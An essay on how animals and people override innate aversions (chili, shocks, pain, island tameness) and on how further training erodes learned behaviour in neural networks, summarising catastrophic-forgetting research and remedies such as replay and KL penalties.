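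Two chimpanzees seem to have learned to like chili despite an innate aversion to it. *Some chimps like it [spiced crackers] hot* (Improbable Research, 2010) describes a study by Rozin and the chimpanzee specialist Keith Kennel in which a caretaker gave the animals increasingly hot crackers. Both came to prefer the hot ones, and the preference was stable over months. Rozin and Kennel also reported a few American pets that had acquired a taste for hot food. Unlike the village dogs and pigs, the chimpanzees got their chili from a person they knew, and the pets probably did too. The evidence is weak because it covers so few animals, but it makes it hard to argue that only humans can reverse this aversion.

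### Enjoying a false alarm

Rozin calls his own explanation benign masochism. The mouth reacts to the burn as if it were injured, and people enjoy the mismatch between that reaction and their knowledge that nothing is wrong. Roller coasters and horror films could work the same way. On this account the unpleasant signal has to persist, because the enjoyment depends on it.

The cracker results fit this well, since a person who enjoys the alarm should want it as strong as they can stand, and many chili likers do. Rozin and his colleagues later asked 243 students and 147 people recruited online to rate 29 activities that usually start out unpleasant, on a scale from 0 to 100. Spicy food averaged 55, and 64% of people rated it above 50. People also tended to like the body's defensive reactions, such as sweating and watering eyes during a hot meal, which suggests that they don't like chili only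 for its flavour.

The researchers then asked some of the online group whether their favourite version of an activity was the most extreme they could tolerate. For roller coasters, 59% agreed, as did 82% of those who strongly liked them. For painful massages, only 24% agreed. The pattern is common, but it doesn't hold for every reversed aversion or every person.

Nobody in Rozin's work seems to enjoy nausea, which also makes sense if people have to feel safe to enjoy an unpleasant sensation. Nausea usually means that something is wrong, and a nauseated person can't easily rule that out.

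These are all self-reports from Americans, and they can't show what caused the liking. People may prefer a level just below the unbearable because the benefit of chili rises steadily with its strength, while the pain hardly matters until it suddenly becomes severe. A general ability to enjoy false alarms doesn't explain much either. People who liked the burn of chili were not especially likely to enjoy other kinds of pain, and flashes of cold, like the first seconds in a cold sea, had an average rating of only 17 out of 100.

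Rozin thinks this pleasure should be distinctively human, because it takes a thought ("this can't hurt me") to override the alarm. If he is right that the thought is necessary, either the chimpanzees' behavior has another explanation or they are capable of a similar thought.

### When a shock meant food

Dogs in Ivan Pavlov's laboratory seemed to change even more strikingly. His colleague Eroféeva applied a weak electric current to a dog's skin before each feeding and gradually made it stronger. Pavlov (1927) reports in *Conditioned Reflexes* that even when the current had become extremely powerful, the dog responded by turning towards the place where food appeared, licking its lips and salivating. The response was stable for months, and burning or wounding the skin also produced it. The dogs' pulse and breathing hardly changed, although such injuries normally have a marked effect on both,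 so the dogs don't seem to have been merely tolerating the injuries.

The training failed, however, when the current went through skin lying directly over bone. Pavlov concluded that a stimulus can be diverted from an inborn response to a new one only if the new response is stronger, and he thought the threat of injury to bone was too strong for hunger to override.

Then the researchers tried the shock on other parts of the first dog's skin. At first it still salivated, but when they added one more place, it stopped salivating and reacted with violent defence. It did so wherever they applied the current, even when the current was too weak to have affected it before training. A second dog broke down at the ninth new place. A third kept salivating through thirteen new places, but broke down when the researchers shocked several of the places on the same day. After three months they retrained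 one of the dogs, with more difficulty than the first time. The other two didn't recover even after a longer rest.

Pavlov believed that the training had been inhibiting the inborn defence all along and that this inhibition eventually failed. In the terms used for learned fears, the aversion had been suppressed. He was probably right about the strong shocks. But the dogs had never defended themselves against the very weak currents, so some of their violent reaction must have been new. Months of shocks may have made them more sensitive or taught them a new fear, much as mice that had lost their fear of a looming disc could learn to fear it again.

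### Pairing a fear with food

Psychologists call this kind of training counterconditioning. It pairs a stimulus that an animal avoids with something the animal wants, whereas extinction only presents the stimulus without the harm. Most later experiments have used a learned signal of pain instead of the pain itself.

Brooks, Hale and colleagues (1995), in *Reinstatement after counterconditioning*, first taught rats that a signal meant a foot shock. They then paired the signal with three food pellets until the rats went to the food cup when it started. Rats that had learned about the shock took longer to do this than rats that hadn't, but they caught up. In the next experiment, with 48 rats, some got six or eight shocks without the signal after the food training. The next day, the signal made these rats hold back from the cup again, but only if they had received the shocks in the box used for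 the test. Fear of a counterconditioned signal can also return with time, or when the animal goes back to the place where it learned the fear. So the food had suppressed the fear without erasing it, as extinction does.

The physiologist Jerzy Konorski explained this by proposing that the brain has one system for things worth approaching and another for things worth avoiding, and that each inhibits the other. A dog that strongly expects food would then be less able to respond defensively, but only while the expectation lasts. In rabbits, pairing a signal for something pleasant with a mild shock near the eye does weaken the rabbit's pleasant response to that signal, and pairing a signal for the shock with something pleasant weakens the defensive response.

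Counterconditioning can also change how much something hurts. In *Verbal modeling, counterconditioning, and operant conditioning are effective in nocebo hyperalgesia attenuation*, people learned to feel more pain when a sham treatment accompanied a painful stimulus, and counterconditioning reduced this added pain. It changed what people had learned to associate with the treatment, but the stimulus still hurt when the treatment was absent.

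### A second meaning or a new feeling?

Eroféeva's dogs might have stopped minding the shock, or they might still have disliked it but learned that it signaled food. Their salivation doesn't show which, because dogs also salivate at the sound of a metronome if food usually follows, and that isn't taken as evidence that they like the sound. The dogs also stood in a harness and had no way to ask for a shock or refuse one.

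A better test, as with the hot plate, would be to stop the food permanently and see whether a dog that was free to choose still went to the shock. Eroféeva's dogs would probably have avoided it. Their calm pulse suggests that expecting food suppressed their distress as well as outweighing the shock, but both effects could occur without the dogs liking the shock.

Chili likers choose the hot dish even when a plain one is on the table, a choice the dogs were never offered. Their behaviour has reversed, but if Rozin is right, this may have happened without lifetime learning changing the penalty in the reward function. The burn could still count for −5, like the one from the hot plate, while the pleasure of a harmless alarm adds +7. Studies of people watching frightening or sad films support this explanation, because those who enjoy them report pleasant and unpleasant feelings at the same time.

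If the burn itself has become pleasant, a chili lover should enjoy it whatever its source. If the pleasure instead depends on knowing that the burn is harmless, a chili lover who sips from an unlabelled bottle and feels exactly the same burn should be alarmed. I expect most would spit the liquid out.

### Why mostly people?

Given a free choice, an animal whose aversion has turned into a liking seeks out the stimulus, while one whose aversion is only suppressed has no reason to. The original aversion may persist in both cases, so a reversal isn't necessarily deeper or more permanent than suppression.

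Reasoning could explain why people reverse aversions so much more often than other animals, but the evidence is indirect. It rests largely on the failure of rats, dogs and pigs to do the same, and those animals also got their chili differently. Villagers' children ate it at meals with relatives who enjoyed it. In WGBH's *How do we grow to like the foods we once hated* (2015), Rozin points out that most people would never try chili a second time if their family didn't keep serving it. Culture therefore provides repeated exposure, and perhaps reassurance too. Rats can also learn from each other what to eat, so the human advantage is a matter of degree.

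Choice might also matter. Rozin and Schiller found that gradually increasing exposure seemed to be enough to produce a liking in people but not in rats. People can usually keep the burn from becoming truly unpleasant by taking a smaller bite or stopping. A rat with chili in all its food can only eat it or go hungry. But the village dogs had some choice about what they ate and still preferred plain food.

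Company seems the most promising of the three, because it changes rats' preferences and because the few animals known to like chili lived closely with people. A fairer test could use puppies from one litter. Some would find chili in their scraps, and others would be hand-fed the same food by a family eating it too. Half of each group would always have a plain alternative. If the hand-fed puppies grew up choosing the hot food, liking chili would not require thinking that the burn is harmless.

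## Why did evolution leave most aversions open to override?

Mice stop running from shadows after a few minutes if the shadows prove harmless, bees feed at hot feeders if the sugar is good enough, and some people come to enjoy chili. Aversions keep animals from being eaten or burned, but an animal that could never act against them would waste time and energy fleeing, because most of the things that alarm it turn out to be harmless.

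### The smoke detector principle

An impala hears a noise behind a bush. It is too loud for a mouse but not loud enough to be certainly a lion. The psychiatrist Randolph Nesse, in *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* (2005), worked out when the impala should run. Let C be the cost of running, L the loss from an attack that running would prevent, and p the probability that the noise came from a lion. Running costs C whether or not there is a lion. Staying costs p × L on average. The impala should therefore run whenever p × L is greater than C, or

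p > C/L

Nesse supposes that an impala uses 300 kilocalories to run from a lion and that an attack does damage equivalent to 300,000. The ratio is 1 to 1,000, so the impala should run from any noise with more than a 0.1% chance of being a lion. For noises right at that threshold, 999 out of 1,000 runs are false alarms. Nesse calls this the smoke detector principle, because people put up with many false alarms from a smoke detector to avoid missing one fire.

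The figure of 999 applies only to the faintest noises worth running from, since louder ones are more often lions. Nesse also calculated the share of false alarms over a whole range of cues, assuming that one cue in ten comes from a real danger and that missing a danger is again about 1,000 times as harmful as fleeing needlessly. If the average dangerous cue is two standard deviations stronger than the average harmless one, 89% of flights are false alarms. If it is four standard deviations stronger, 65% are, and the animal still flees from more than 99.9% of the dangers. By the same formulas, it flees from 91% of harmless cues in the first case and 21% in the second.

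Learning, like sharper hearing, can improve an animal's judgement of danger. An impala that learns to recognise the sound of a warthog can ignore it without becoming less safe from lions. *The smoke detector principle* (Nesse, 2018) makes the general point that more information allows fewer false alarms without reducing safety. The more false alarms an animal is born to react to, the more it can gain by learning which ones to ignore.

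Experience can also make an animal more cautious, because an attack is evidence that predators are about. Elwood (2025), in *Changing priorities about protective shelters*, describes how amphipods, which are small crustaceans, spent more time in a dark refuge after electric shocks. The effect wore off within about 90 minutes. When predatory fish were in the water, the shocked amphipods survived better than the others. But this adjustment can go wrong. Nesse suggests that people who have a panic attack for no reason react as if they had met a real danger, which makes the next attack more likely.

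Nesse's numbers are illustrations. He could find no measurements, for any real defence, of how much dangerous and harmless cues overlap, so the principle explains why false alarms are common but can't predict how common they should be in impalas.

### How good does the learner have to be?

An animal that learns to ignore false alarms will sometimes ignore a real one. As an illustration, suppose an animal meets something it is averse to 1,000 times in its life. It would gain 2 units each time it overrode the aversion in 50 of these encounters, and lose 20 each time it did so in the other 950.

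| Animal | Gains | Losses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never overrides | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Overrides, and errs in 1% of the 950 | 100 | 190 | −90 |
| Overrides, and errs in 0.2% of the 950 | 100 | 38 | +62 |

Only the careless learner would be better off with an absolute aversion. A learner does equally well with or without one at an error rate of about 0.53%, or one mistake in 190 encounters. If a mistake did 1,000 units of harm instead of 20, that break-even rate would fall to about one in 9,500.

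A middle course is to allow override but attach a penalty to it. Suppose that 10 of the 50 good opportunities are worth 6 each and the other 40 are worth 1 each, so the total is still 100. A penalty of the right size would stop the animal from acting for the small gains. Suppose it also prevented four-fifths of the careless learner's mistakes, because the animal made most of them for small gains. The careless learner would then gain 60 and lose 38, for a total of +22, which is better than its result with either an absolute aversion or free override. An animal with mediocre judgement may therefore do best with an aversion it can override only for something important.

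### Why isn't pain a little red flag?

Pain is a severe penalty of this kind. In *The Greatest Show on Earth* (2009), the biologist Richard Dawkins asked why it has to hurt so much. An animal that picks up a red-hot cinder needs to drop it and not pick one up again, but in principle something like a little red flag going up in the brain could achieve that painlessly.

Dawkins tentatively suggested that a painless warning would lose too often to the brain's other desires. People under torture sometimes endure terrible pain rather than betray their comrades, although this does nothing for their genes. They would hold out far more easily if the warning were painless. Dawkins argued that natural selection would favour painless warnings only if nothing ever overruled them. Torture and ideology are too recent to have shaped pain, but he expected other animals to face equivalent conflicts.

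On his blog, Marginal Revolution, the economist Tyler Cowen quoted Dawkins on this idea under the heading *Pain as an agency problem*. In economics, an agency problem arises when somebody acts on another's behalf but has different interests, as when a manager runs a company for its shareholders. Shareholders can't watch every decision, so they use bonuses and dismissals to make the manager's interests more like theirs. In this analogy, the genes are the shareholders, the brain is the manager, and pain is the penalty that keeps the brain's decisions from straying too far from the genes' "interest" in reproduction.

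In the passage that Cowen quoted, Dawkins also wondered whether a clever species might need less pain than a less intelligent one, because it can work out for itself what to avoid. The agency argument seems to imply the opposite, since a cleverer animal has more goals of its own and more ways to pursue them. Comparing how much different species suffer could in principle show which effect is larger, but nobody has a reliable way to measure suffering across species.

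Gwern's *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* starts from errors rather than conflicting interests. A brain learns much faster than evolution but can be badly wrong, whereas evolution selects on what actually happens to the animal. Gwern imagines a mind that feels no pain and enjoys doing whatever it has planned. It runs happily across burning sand towards an oasis, and if the oasis isn't there, nothing makes it stop before its feet are ruined. In a real animal, the pain continues whatever the plan predicts, and if the reward never comes, the pain eventually makes the animal stop.

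Gwern writes that people can force their way through pain for a good enough reason, as when somebody saws off a trapped hand, but also that pain "cannot and must not be overridden". The two claims are compatible if the second is about switching pain off. Somebody sawing off a hand has decided that something else matters more, but they still feel the pain and could change their mind because of it. If they could switch the pain off and did so, they would get no further warning.

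Gwern's best evidence comes from the surgeon Paul Brand, who tried to build an artificial warning system for patients who had lost feeling to leprosy or diabetes. His team made gloves and socks that measured heat and pressure and warned the wearer. Patients ignored the warnings when stopping was inconvenient. The team then added electric shocks, but patients switched the device off, did the dangerous thing, and switched it on again. They knew what the device was for, so lack of information wasn't the problem. However, this is Gwern's summary of Brand's account, and a device strapped on in adulthood is a poor substitute for a warning system that evolved with the brain.

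### What does the strength of pain show?

Pain can be severe but still possible to resist, which suggests that override is sometimes worth it and that animals would do it too often if it were easier. If acting against pain were always a mistake, an animal would do best with a reflex it couldn't resist, and agony would be unnecessary, while a mild signal would be enough if acting against pain were harmless.

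Another explanation, which doesn't involve override, is that defences such as pain vary in strength and the body can't always set them exactly right. In one of Nesse's examples, a defence of strength S itself does 0.05 × S of harm, and the harm that still gets through is 1/(S + 0.1). The total is lowest when S is about 4.4. It rises by 0.31 if the defence is 3 units too weak, but by only 0.06 if it is 3 units too strong. Because the error on the weak side is about five times worse, selection should favour a defence that is usually a little stronger than necessary.

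Nesse and Schulkin (2019), in *An evolutionary medicine perspective on pain and its disorders*, apply this reasoning to pain. They argue that disorders of excessive pain are much more common than disorders of deficient pain because excess does less harm to reproduction. Some of pain's severity may therefore be a safety margin against errors in the pain system itself, which would be useful even in an animal that never overrode its aversions. Pain's severity is consistent with Dawkins's and Gwern's explanations but can't confirm either.

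### People who feel no pain

A few people are born unable to feel pain. In the most common well-studied form, they also can't sweat. *Clinical and genetic characteristics of three patients with congenital insensitivity to pain* combined three new cases with 178 from earlier papers. About 75% of these people had injured themselves, for example by biting, and 64% had broken bones or deformed joints. According to *Multidisciplinary Approach for Dental Management of Congenital Insensitivity to Pain with Anhidrosis*, nearly 20% of children with the condition used to die before age three, though early diagnosis and close supervision have improved survival.

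These figures overstate what lack of pain does by itself. People who can't sweat may die of overheating, and 75% of the 181 also had an intellectual disability, which could make injuries more likely. Other forms of the condition show the effect of lack of pain more clearly. *Optical genome mapping identifies a homozygous deletion* describes a boy whose development and understanding were normal at 18 months. Hot liquid had burned his face, neck and body, apparently without hurting him, and he later fractured his skull several times by hitting his head. *Clinical features for diagnosis and management of patients with PRDM12 congenital insensitivity* describes five people with a third form. All had injured themselves many times, and three had bitten off the tip of their tongue as children.

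Less obvious damage comes from sitting still. Most people shift their weight when a position becomes uncomfortable, often without noticing. Dawkins mentions that some people who can't feel pain set timers to remind themselves to move, but can still end up with badly damaged joints. A timer helps as a learned warning, but it can't respond to the state of a particular joint.

People who feel no pain lack the warning as well as the suffering, so their injuries show that animals need some signal of damage, not that the signal has to hurt. People with pain asymbolia are a better test because they feel pain but hardly mind it, which is close to having Dawkins's red flag. They are often badly injured. Gwern also mentions the Marsilis, an Italian family who feel pain only briefly. They have broken bones and scars but have avoided the worst injuries of people who feel no pain. These few cases suggest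 that weaker pain gives weaker protection, as both Dawkins and Gwern would expect.

### How much will a hermit crab put up with?

If aversions are penalties that an animal weighs against other things, the animal should put up with more when more is at stake. This is easy to measure in hermit crabs, which live in empty snail shells and like some kinds much better than others. A crab without a shell is easy prey, so leaving one is very risky. Robert Elwood and Mirjam Appel wired shells to give the crabs inside small electric shocks.

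In the first experiment, the shocks grew stronger every two seconds. Crabs in a preferred kind of shell left at 17.7 volts on average, and crabs in a poorer kind left at 15.0. *A History of Pain Studies and Changing Attitudes* reports that shell quality did not affect the voltage at which the crabs first flinched. Flinching therefore seems to be a fixed reflex, while leaving depends on what the crab would lose.

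In the second experiment, reported in 2009, Elwood and Appel gave every crab ten shocks of the same strength. Fewer crabs left the preferred kind of shell than the less preferred kind. The crabs that stayed still minded the shocks, but the value of the shell outweighed their aversion. When the researchers offered them a new shell, they went to it sooner, inspected it less and were more likely to move in than crabs that had received no shocks. In a later experiment, shocks still had similar effects a day afterwards.

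Elwood also describes an experiment that varied the apparent danger outside the shell. The shocks rose by one volt every ten seconds, up to 25 volts. In plain water, 95% of the crabs left their shells, and with the smell of a harmless animal, 80% did. With the smell of a predator, only 41% left. Oddly, the crabs that left despite the predator's smell held out no longer than crabs in the other groups. Perhaps the smell strongly affected some crabs and barely affected others.

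Nobody trained these crabs to endure shocks for a good shell, and a hermit crab has a far simpler brain than a mouse. *Potential Pain in Fish and Decapods* describes fish that similarly weigh a shock against food or the company of another fish. So graded override doesn't need much intelligence. But hermit crabs don't encounter electric shocks in the wild, so the experiments can't show that the crabs' choices would help them survive there.

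### What happens to fear on islands?

An aversion to predators is useless where there are none, and it seems to weaken on remote islands. Darwin noticed that animals there often let people walk up to them. *Island tameness* (Cooper, Pyron and Garland, 2014) compared 66 species of lizard by how close a walking researcher could get before the animal ran. Researchers could get closer to island lizards than to mainland lizards, and closer still on islands further from the mainland. The most likely reason is that remote islands usually have fewer predators, but other features of island life may contribute.

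Such changes can be fast. In 2003 conservationists moved northern quolls, small carnivorous marsupials, to an Australian island without predators. Jolly, Webb and Phillips (2018), in *The perils of paradise*, tested whether their descendants, 13 generations later, avoided the smells of cats and dingoes. Mainland quolls and their captive-born young avoided the smells, which suggests that the aversion is inborn. The island quolls showed no aversion.

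Losing a fear so quickly suggests that keeping it was a disadvantage, as does the speed at which domesticated animals lose their fear. *Evolutionary dynamics in the Anthropocene* found that plant-eaters lost their defences against predators faster than other animals, possibly because they have to spend much of the day eating poor food, so every interruption matters more.

But some fears last long after the danger has gone. *Overcoming the phantoms of the past* cites California ground squirrels that still recognise rattlesnakes after more than 70,000 years without them. One explanation is that a defence can persist if it does the animal little harm, and the ability to recognise snakes does almost none where there are no snakes. Another is that any remaining predator keeps the whole set of defences in use. Kangaroos and wallabies that lost all their predators soon lost their wariness, while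 those that lost only one or two changed much less.

Harmful fears can persist too, at least for a while. The University of Cambridge reported that small ground finches in the Galápagos still fled unnecessarily more than a decade after people had removed the cats and other introduced predators, losing time they could have spent feeding or raising young. Some island animals are warier than their mainland relatives. In *High Antipredatory Efficiency of Insular Lizards*, 58% of the lizards that researchers chased on seven islands escaped, compared with 14% on the mainland. The paper's title suggests that this is because people had collected too many of the island lizards.

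Natural selection may take a dozen generations to remove a useless aversion, or may never remove it. Learning is much faster. The British Ornithologists' Union describes seabirds on one islet that let researchers come closer after only a few visits. *How to behave when marooned* notes that for many island populations, nobody knows how much of the tameness is inherited and how much each animal learns.

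A learned override is also easier to undo than an evolved loss of the aversion. If a cat arrives on the islet, a seabird that had got used to people can become wary again within its lifetime. The quolls have lost the aversion, and Jolly and colleagues warn that they may be unfit to return to the mainland. Where danger comes and goes, an inherited fear that each animal can learn to suppress is better than one that can only be lost and regained through evolution.

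### When should an aversion be close to absolute?

The illustration with 1,000 encounters suggests that evolution should leave no room for override when a single mistake is usually fatal and good reasons for override are rare. A fatal mistake teaches the animal nothing, so its error rate can't fall with experience. Animals almost never have a good reason to stop breathing for ten minutes, but they often have one to go near a predator. Impalas, for example, have to drink at waterholes where lions wait.

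Gwern observes that people can starve themselves to death but can't kill themselves by refusing to breathe, to sleep or to let their heart beat. Starvation takes weeks, which leaves time to reconsider, and going hungry for a day is often worthwhile, whereas lack of oxygen kills within minutes. Breath-holding also shows that an aversion can be open to override up to a point and nearly impossible to override beyond it. The heartbeat is even safer because the brain can't choose to stop it, so no aversion to stopping it is needed.

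A response can also be fixed because the animal loses little by making it. The hermit crabs flinched at about the same voltage in any shell, and flinching does a crab very little harm. Leaving the shell could kill it, and whether a crab left depended on the circumstances. If this pattern is general, animals should have fixed responses where they lose almost nothing by obeying the aversion, and flexible ones where obeying it means giving up food, shelter or a mate. Researchers could test this by ranking many defences by how much the animal gives up, then seeing how far a reward, or the lack of a better option, can shift each one.

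### Did animals evolve to override their aversions?

Natural selection might have favoured learning in general, with override as a by-product. An animal that learns where to find food has to compare options, and a large enough reward can then outweigh any finite penalty. In the simulations where evolution set only the rewards for food and predators, for instance, agents could act against an evolved fear simply because they learned from the total reward.

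This view accounts well for overrides that don't help reproduction, such as hunger strikes and resistance to torture. It is also the simpler explanation of the hermit crabs, because any animal that weighs harms against benefits would give up a better shell less readily. The crabs would make the same apparently sensible choices whether selection had favoured override itself or only the ability to compare.

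Animals have specific mechanisms for weakening pain when they are in danger or very hungry. Selection probably favoured these mechanisms because animals that could ignore an injury at the right moment left more young. They are the best evidence against the idea that override is a by-product of a general ability to compare options, because an animal with that ability could choose food despite the pain, without the pain being weakened.

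But these innate mechanisms work in situations that the animal's ancestors met repeatedly, so they aren't evidence that selection favoured the ability to learn new overrides, such as a mouse's ability to ignore a harmless shadow on a screen. Both views may be partly right, with general learning making override possible and selection setting how difficult it is.

Island animals could help show whether selection acts on override itself or override is only a by-product of general learning. If selection acts on override, animals from places where predators come and go should learn to ignore harmless alarms faster than animals from places where predators are always present, even if both start out equally afraid and learn where food is equally quickly. If override is only a by-product, the two populations should differ in how fast they unlearn fear only when they also differ in how fast they learn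 everything else.

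## Why does further training wear away what a neural network has learned?

Northern quolls on an island without predators lost their fear of cats within 13 generations. A neural network can lose an aversion in a single round of training, even if that training is unrelated to what it avoids. The network uses the same weights for many situations, so training on one can change its behavior in another. Researchers call severe losses of this kind catastrophic forgetting.

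### A robot with two weights

*Fine-tuning Reinforcement Learning Models is Secretly a Forgetting Mitigation Problem* (Wołczyk, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) shows further training wearing away earlier learning in an agent that has only two weights and has to fetch an apple and carry it home. The same kind of agent can be a robot with a hot plate.

The robot senses a single number x, which is 0.5 at the plate and −0.5 on ordinary floor. It works out a score, wx + b, and steps forward with probability

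1/(1 + e^−(wx + b))

Suppose the designer starts both weights, w and b, at zero and trains the robot at the plate, penalising every step forward, until w is −2 and b is −4. The score at the plate is then −5, so the robot steps onto the plate 0.7% of the time. On ordinary floor the score is −3, and the robot moves forward 4.7% of the time.

A second round of training rewards the robot for moving forward and takes place entirely on ordinary floor. Each update changes a weight in proportion to its effect on the score, so w falls by 0.5 for every 1 that b rises. By the time the floor score reaches 5, w is −5.2 and b is 2.4. The robot then moves forward on the floor 99.3% of the time. At the plate the score is −0.2, so the robot steps onto the plate 45% of the time, although it never encountered the plate in the second round.

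Two weights are enough to hold both lessons. With w at −10 and b at 0, the robot would cross the floor as readily and avoid the plate as strongly as before, but training on the floor alone doesn't favor those values. The damage also depends on how the robot senses the two situations. If x were 1 in one situation and −1 in the other, the floor training would leave the plate's score unchanged. If the values were 2 and −2, it would strengthen the aversion.

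### Direct and collateral erosion

The robot loses its aversion through collateral erosion, in which the new training changes the weights that encode the aversion even though nothing in that training opposes it. In direct erosion, the new training rewards the avoided act itself, for example because there is food on the far side of the plate.

Under direct erosion, preserving the aversion means giving up reward, so the designer has to decide which matters more. If the erosion is collateral, there may be weights that preserve the aversion without losing reward, as there are for the robot. The designer can tell the two apart by repeating the training with some of the old plate examples mixed in. If the robot keeps its aversion and earns as much reward as before, the erosion was collateral.

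A robot that has lost its aversion as a side effect of further training may relearn it, but only by being burned, and only if its reward function penalises burns.

### Forgetting what comes later

Wołczyk and colleagues studied this problem in pretrained agents that continue learning by reinforcement. They divide a task into situations the agent meets from the start and situations it reaches only once it does well. While the agent practises the early part, it can forget how to handle the later part. They identify two conditions in which this happens.

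In the first case, called a state coverage gap, pretraining covered only the later part of the task. The researchers trained an agent to play the video game Montezuma's Revenge from Room 7 onwards, then had it start from the first room. As it learned the early rooms, its success rate in Room 7 fell considerably. It started reaching Room 7 after about 20 million steps and improved there, but never regained its original level. In another experiment, a simulated robot arm that could already push an object around a wall had to learn a sequence of tasks that began with using a hammer. After 100,000 steps, its success rate on the wall task had fallen to zero. It learned the whole sequence hardly any better than an arm with no pretraining.

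In the second condition, called an imperfect cloning gap, the agent is a slightly flawed copy of an expert, and its errors keep it from reaching the later parts of a task. The researchers used a network that had learned the dungeon game NetHack by imitating a rule-based program over 115 billion steps of play. It scored about 5,000 points but rarely left the first level. Ordinary fine-tuning made it worse. Adding a penalty for departing from the pretrained network's choices raised the score to over 10,000, a record for a neural network at the time.

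Lipton's networks forgot catastrophes because they had learned to avoid them, whereas these agents forgot situations they had not yet reached. An aversion to something rare or distant could disappear in either way. The agents were small (the NetHack network had 33 million weights), but in the robot-arm task the forgetting persisted at every network size the researchers tried.

### Forgetting on a fixed set of questions

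In those games, the agent's progress changed the situations it met. Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) report in *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* that a language model can forget even when its training questions are drawn at random from a fixed set. The model answers each question several times, and training favours the answers that score above the group's average. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from that question. As the model changes, so do the questions it can learn from and the answers it gives to them. The researchers call the resulting loss endogenous forgetting because it comes from changes in the model itself.

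Average accuracy can hide this loss, so they separate it out. Let m(0) be the model's chance of answering a question correctly at the start, m(t) its chance now, and m∗ its best so far. Then

m(t) − m(0) = [m∗ − m(0)] − [m∗ − m(t)]

Averaged over all questions, the first bracket is the attained gain and the second is the unrecovered loss. The table shows results for Qwen3-8B-Base, an 8-billion-parameter model, on mathematics. In the replay run, the model also trained on correct answers stored from earlier in the run.

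| | Ordinary training | With replay |
|---|---|---|
| Attained gain (points) | 28.2 | 22.1 |
| Unrecovered loss (points) | 17.5 | 4.5 |
| Final accuracy (23.7% at the start) | 34.4% | 41.3% |
| Chance of at least one right answer in 64 attempts (77.3% at the start) | 68.8% | 75.5% |

Replay made the model learn less, but it also reduced the unrecovered loss in seven of eight comparisons. The exception was a set of puzzles in which letters stand for digits. With ordinary training, the model lost almost nothing on that set because it had largely stopped learning within 150 steps. It ended at 31.8% accuracy, compared with 58.6% with replay.

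To test whether drift was the cause, Shen and colleagues collected the correct answers from reinforcement learning runs and trained fresh copies of each model to imitate them, one copy on the answers in their original order and the other on the same answers shuffled. The original order led to more unrecovered loss in all six comparisons. For a Llama model learning to code, that loss was 12.4 points in the original order and 4.3 when shuffled. But the original order also produced a larger attained gain in every comparison and a higher final accuracy in two of them.

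An aversion could fade in the same way even if the designer keeps the hot plate in the training set. A robot that avoids the plate on every attempt gets the same score every time, so those attempts don't reinforce the aversion, while training on other tasks keeps changing the weights. Once the robot touches the plate on some attempts, its scores differ and the penalty can teach it again. The aversion might therefore weaken and recover repeatedly, with some burns each time.

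### Does reinforcement learning forget less than imitation?

In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, usually from people or another model. *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025) compared it with reinforcement learning by training models on one task and measuring the average drop in accuracy on others. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, in percentage points.

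| Trained on | Imitation: gain | Imitation: drop elsewhere | Reinforcement: gain | Reinforcement: drop elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 25.2 | 27.8 | 18.4 | 3.4 |
| General knowledge | 11.1 | 38.5 | 14.6 | None |
| Arithmetic puzzles | 25.5 | 36.4 | 60.4 | None |

Balasubramanian and Kasiviswanathan (2026), in *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training*, explain why imitation can destroy what a model has learned. Suppose a model gives its old behaviour probability s and a new behaviour probability 1 − s. If every training example shows the new behaviour, the probability of each example is proportional to 1 − s, which is highest when s is zero. Training therefore removes the old behaviour, however well the model had learned it. They also prove that reinforcement learning can keep the old behaviour, but the proof assumes that the target policy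 still includes that behaviour. This assumption fails in direct erosion, because the reward favours a policy without the aversion.

A model may also forget less under reinforcement learning because it learns from its own answers, and so from things it already does. Chen and colleagues found that this mattered more than the KL penalty, since removing the penalty made little difference in most of their tests. Imitation also caused little or no forgetting when the model imitated its own correct answers and produced a fresh set for each pass through the data, but a single set from the original model wasn't enough.

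Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, argue that how much a model forgets depends on how far its answers on the new task move from those of the original model, as measured by KL divergence. They prove that, under certain conditions, reinforcement learning with right-or-wrong rewards finds the successful policy closest to the starting one. KL divergence explained 96% of the variation in forgetting in a small image network and 71% in language models. When they trained the image network to imitate the correct labels closest to its original answers, it forgot even less than with reinforcement learning.

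Other results suggest that distance is only part of the explanation. Chen and colleagues found a correlation of just 0.52 between KL divergence and forgetting. In *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026), the model trained by reinforcement moved further in KL divergence than the one trained by imitation but kept more of its earlier abilities and internal circuits. *Post-Training is About States, Not Tokens* (2026) used a different measure of drift and found that two models had drifted equally far, though one retained 83% of its earlier performance and the other 95%.

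Imitation does less damage when the examples suit the model. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that a Qwen model that imitated a larger Qwen model forgot less than a Gemma model that imitated the same answers. The Qwen model also scored higher on one science test than the models trained by reinforcement. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, reinforcement learning caused more forgetting when the new behaviour was far from the old. That might explain why the game-playing agents forgot so much, since they had a lot to learn before they reached anything familiar. Learning from its own behaviour also can't remind an agent of places it never visits.

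### What each remedy holds in place

The two-weight robot shows how differently the usual remedies work. In each row of the table, training continues until the robot moves forward on ordinary floor 99.3% of the time.

| Remedy | Final w | Final b | Chance of stepping onto the plate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −5.2 | 2.4 | 45% |
| KL penalty, measured only on the floor | −5.2 | 2.4 | 45% |
| Replay that keeps the plate's score at −5 | −10 | 0 | 0.7% |
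| Anchoring each weight by its importance | −10 | 0 | 0.7% |
| Freezing w | −2 | 4 | 95% |
| Freezing b | −18 | −4 | 0.0002% |

A KL penalty keeps the agent's choices close to the original model's, but only in the situations where training measures them. When the robot trains on the floor, the penalty slows its learning and does nothing specific to preserve its behaviour around the plate. A KL penalty worked very well in NetHack but failed completely in Montezuma's Revenge and with the robot arm, because it tied the agent to its pretrained behaviour in the early part of the task, which pretraining hadn't covered. Shen and colleagues found that a KL penalty during training on mathematics reduced the improvement and still left more lost ability unrecovered than replay did. The model had acquired some of those abilities during the run, and a penalty based on the original model can't protect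 them. This weakness matters less for an installed aversion, which is already present in the original model.

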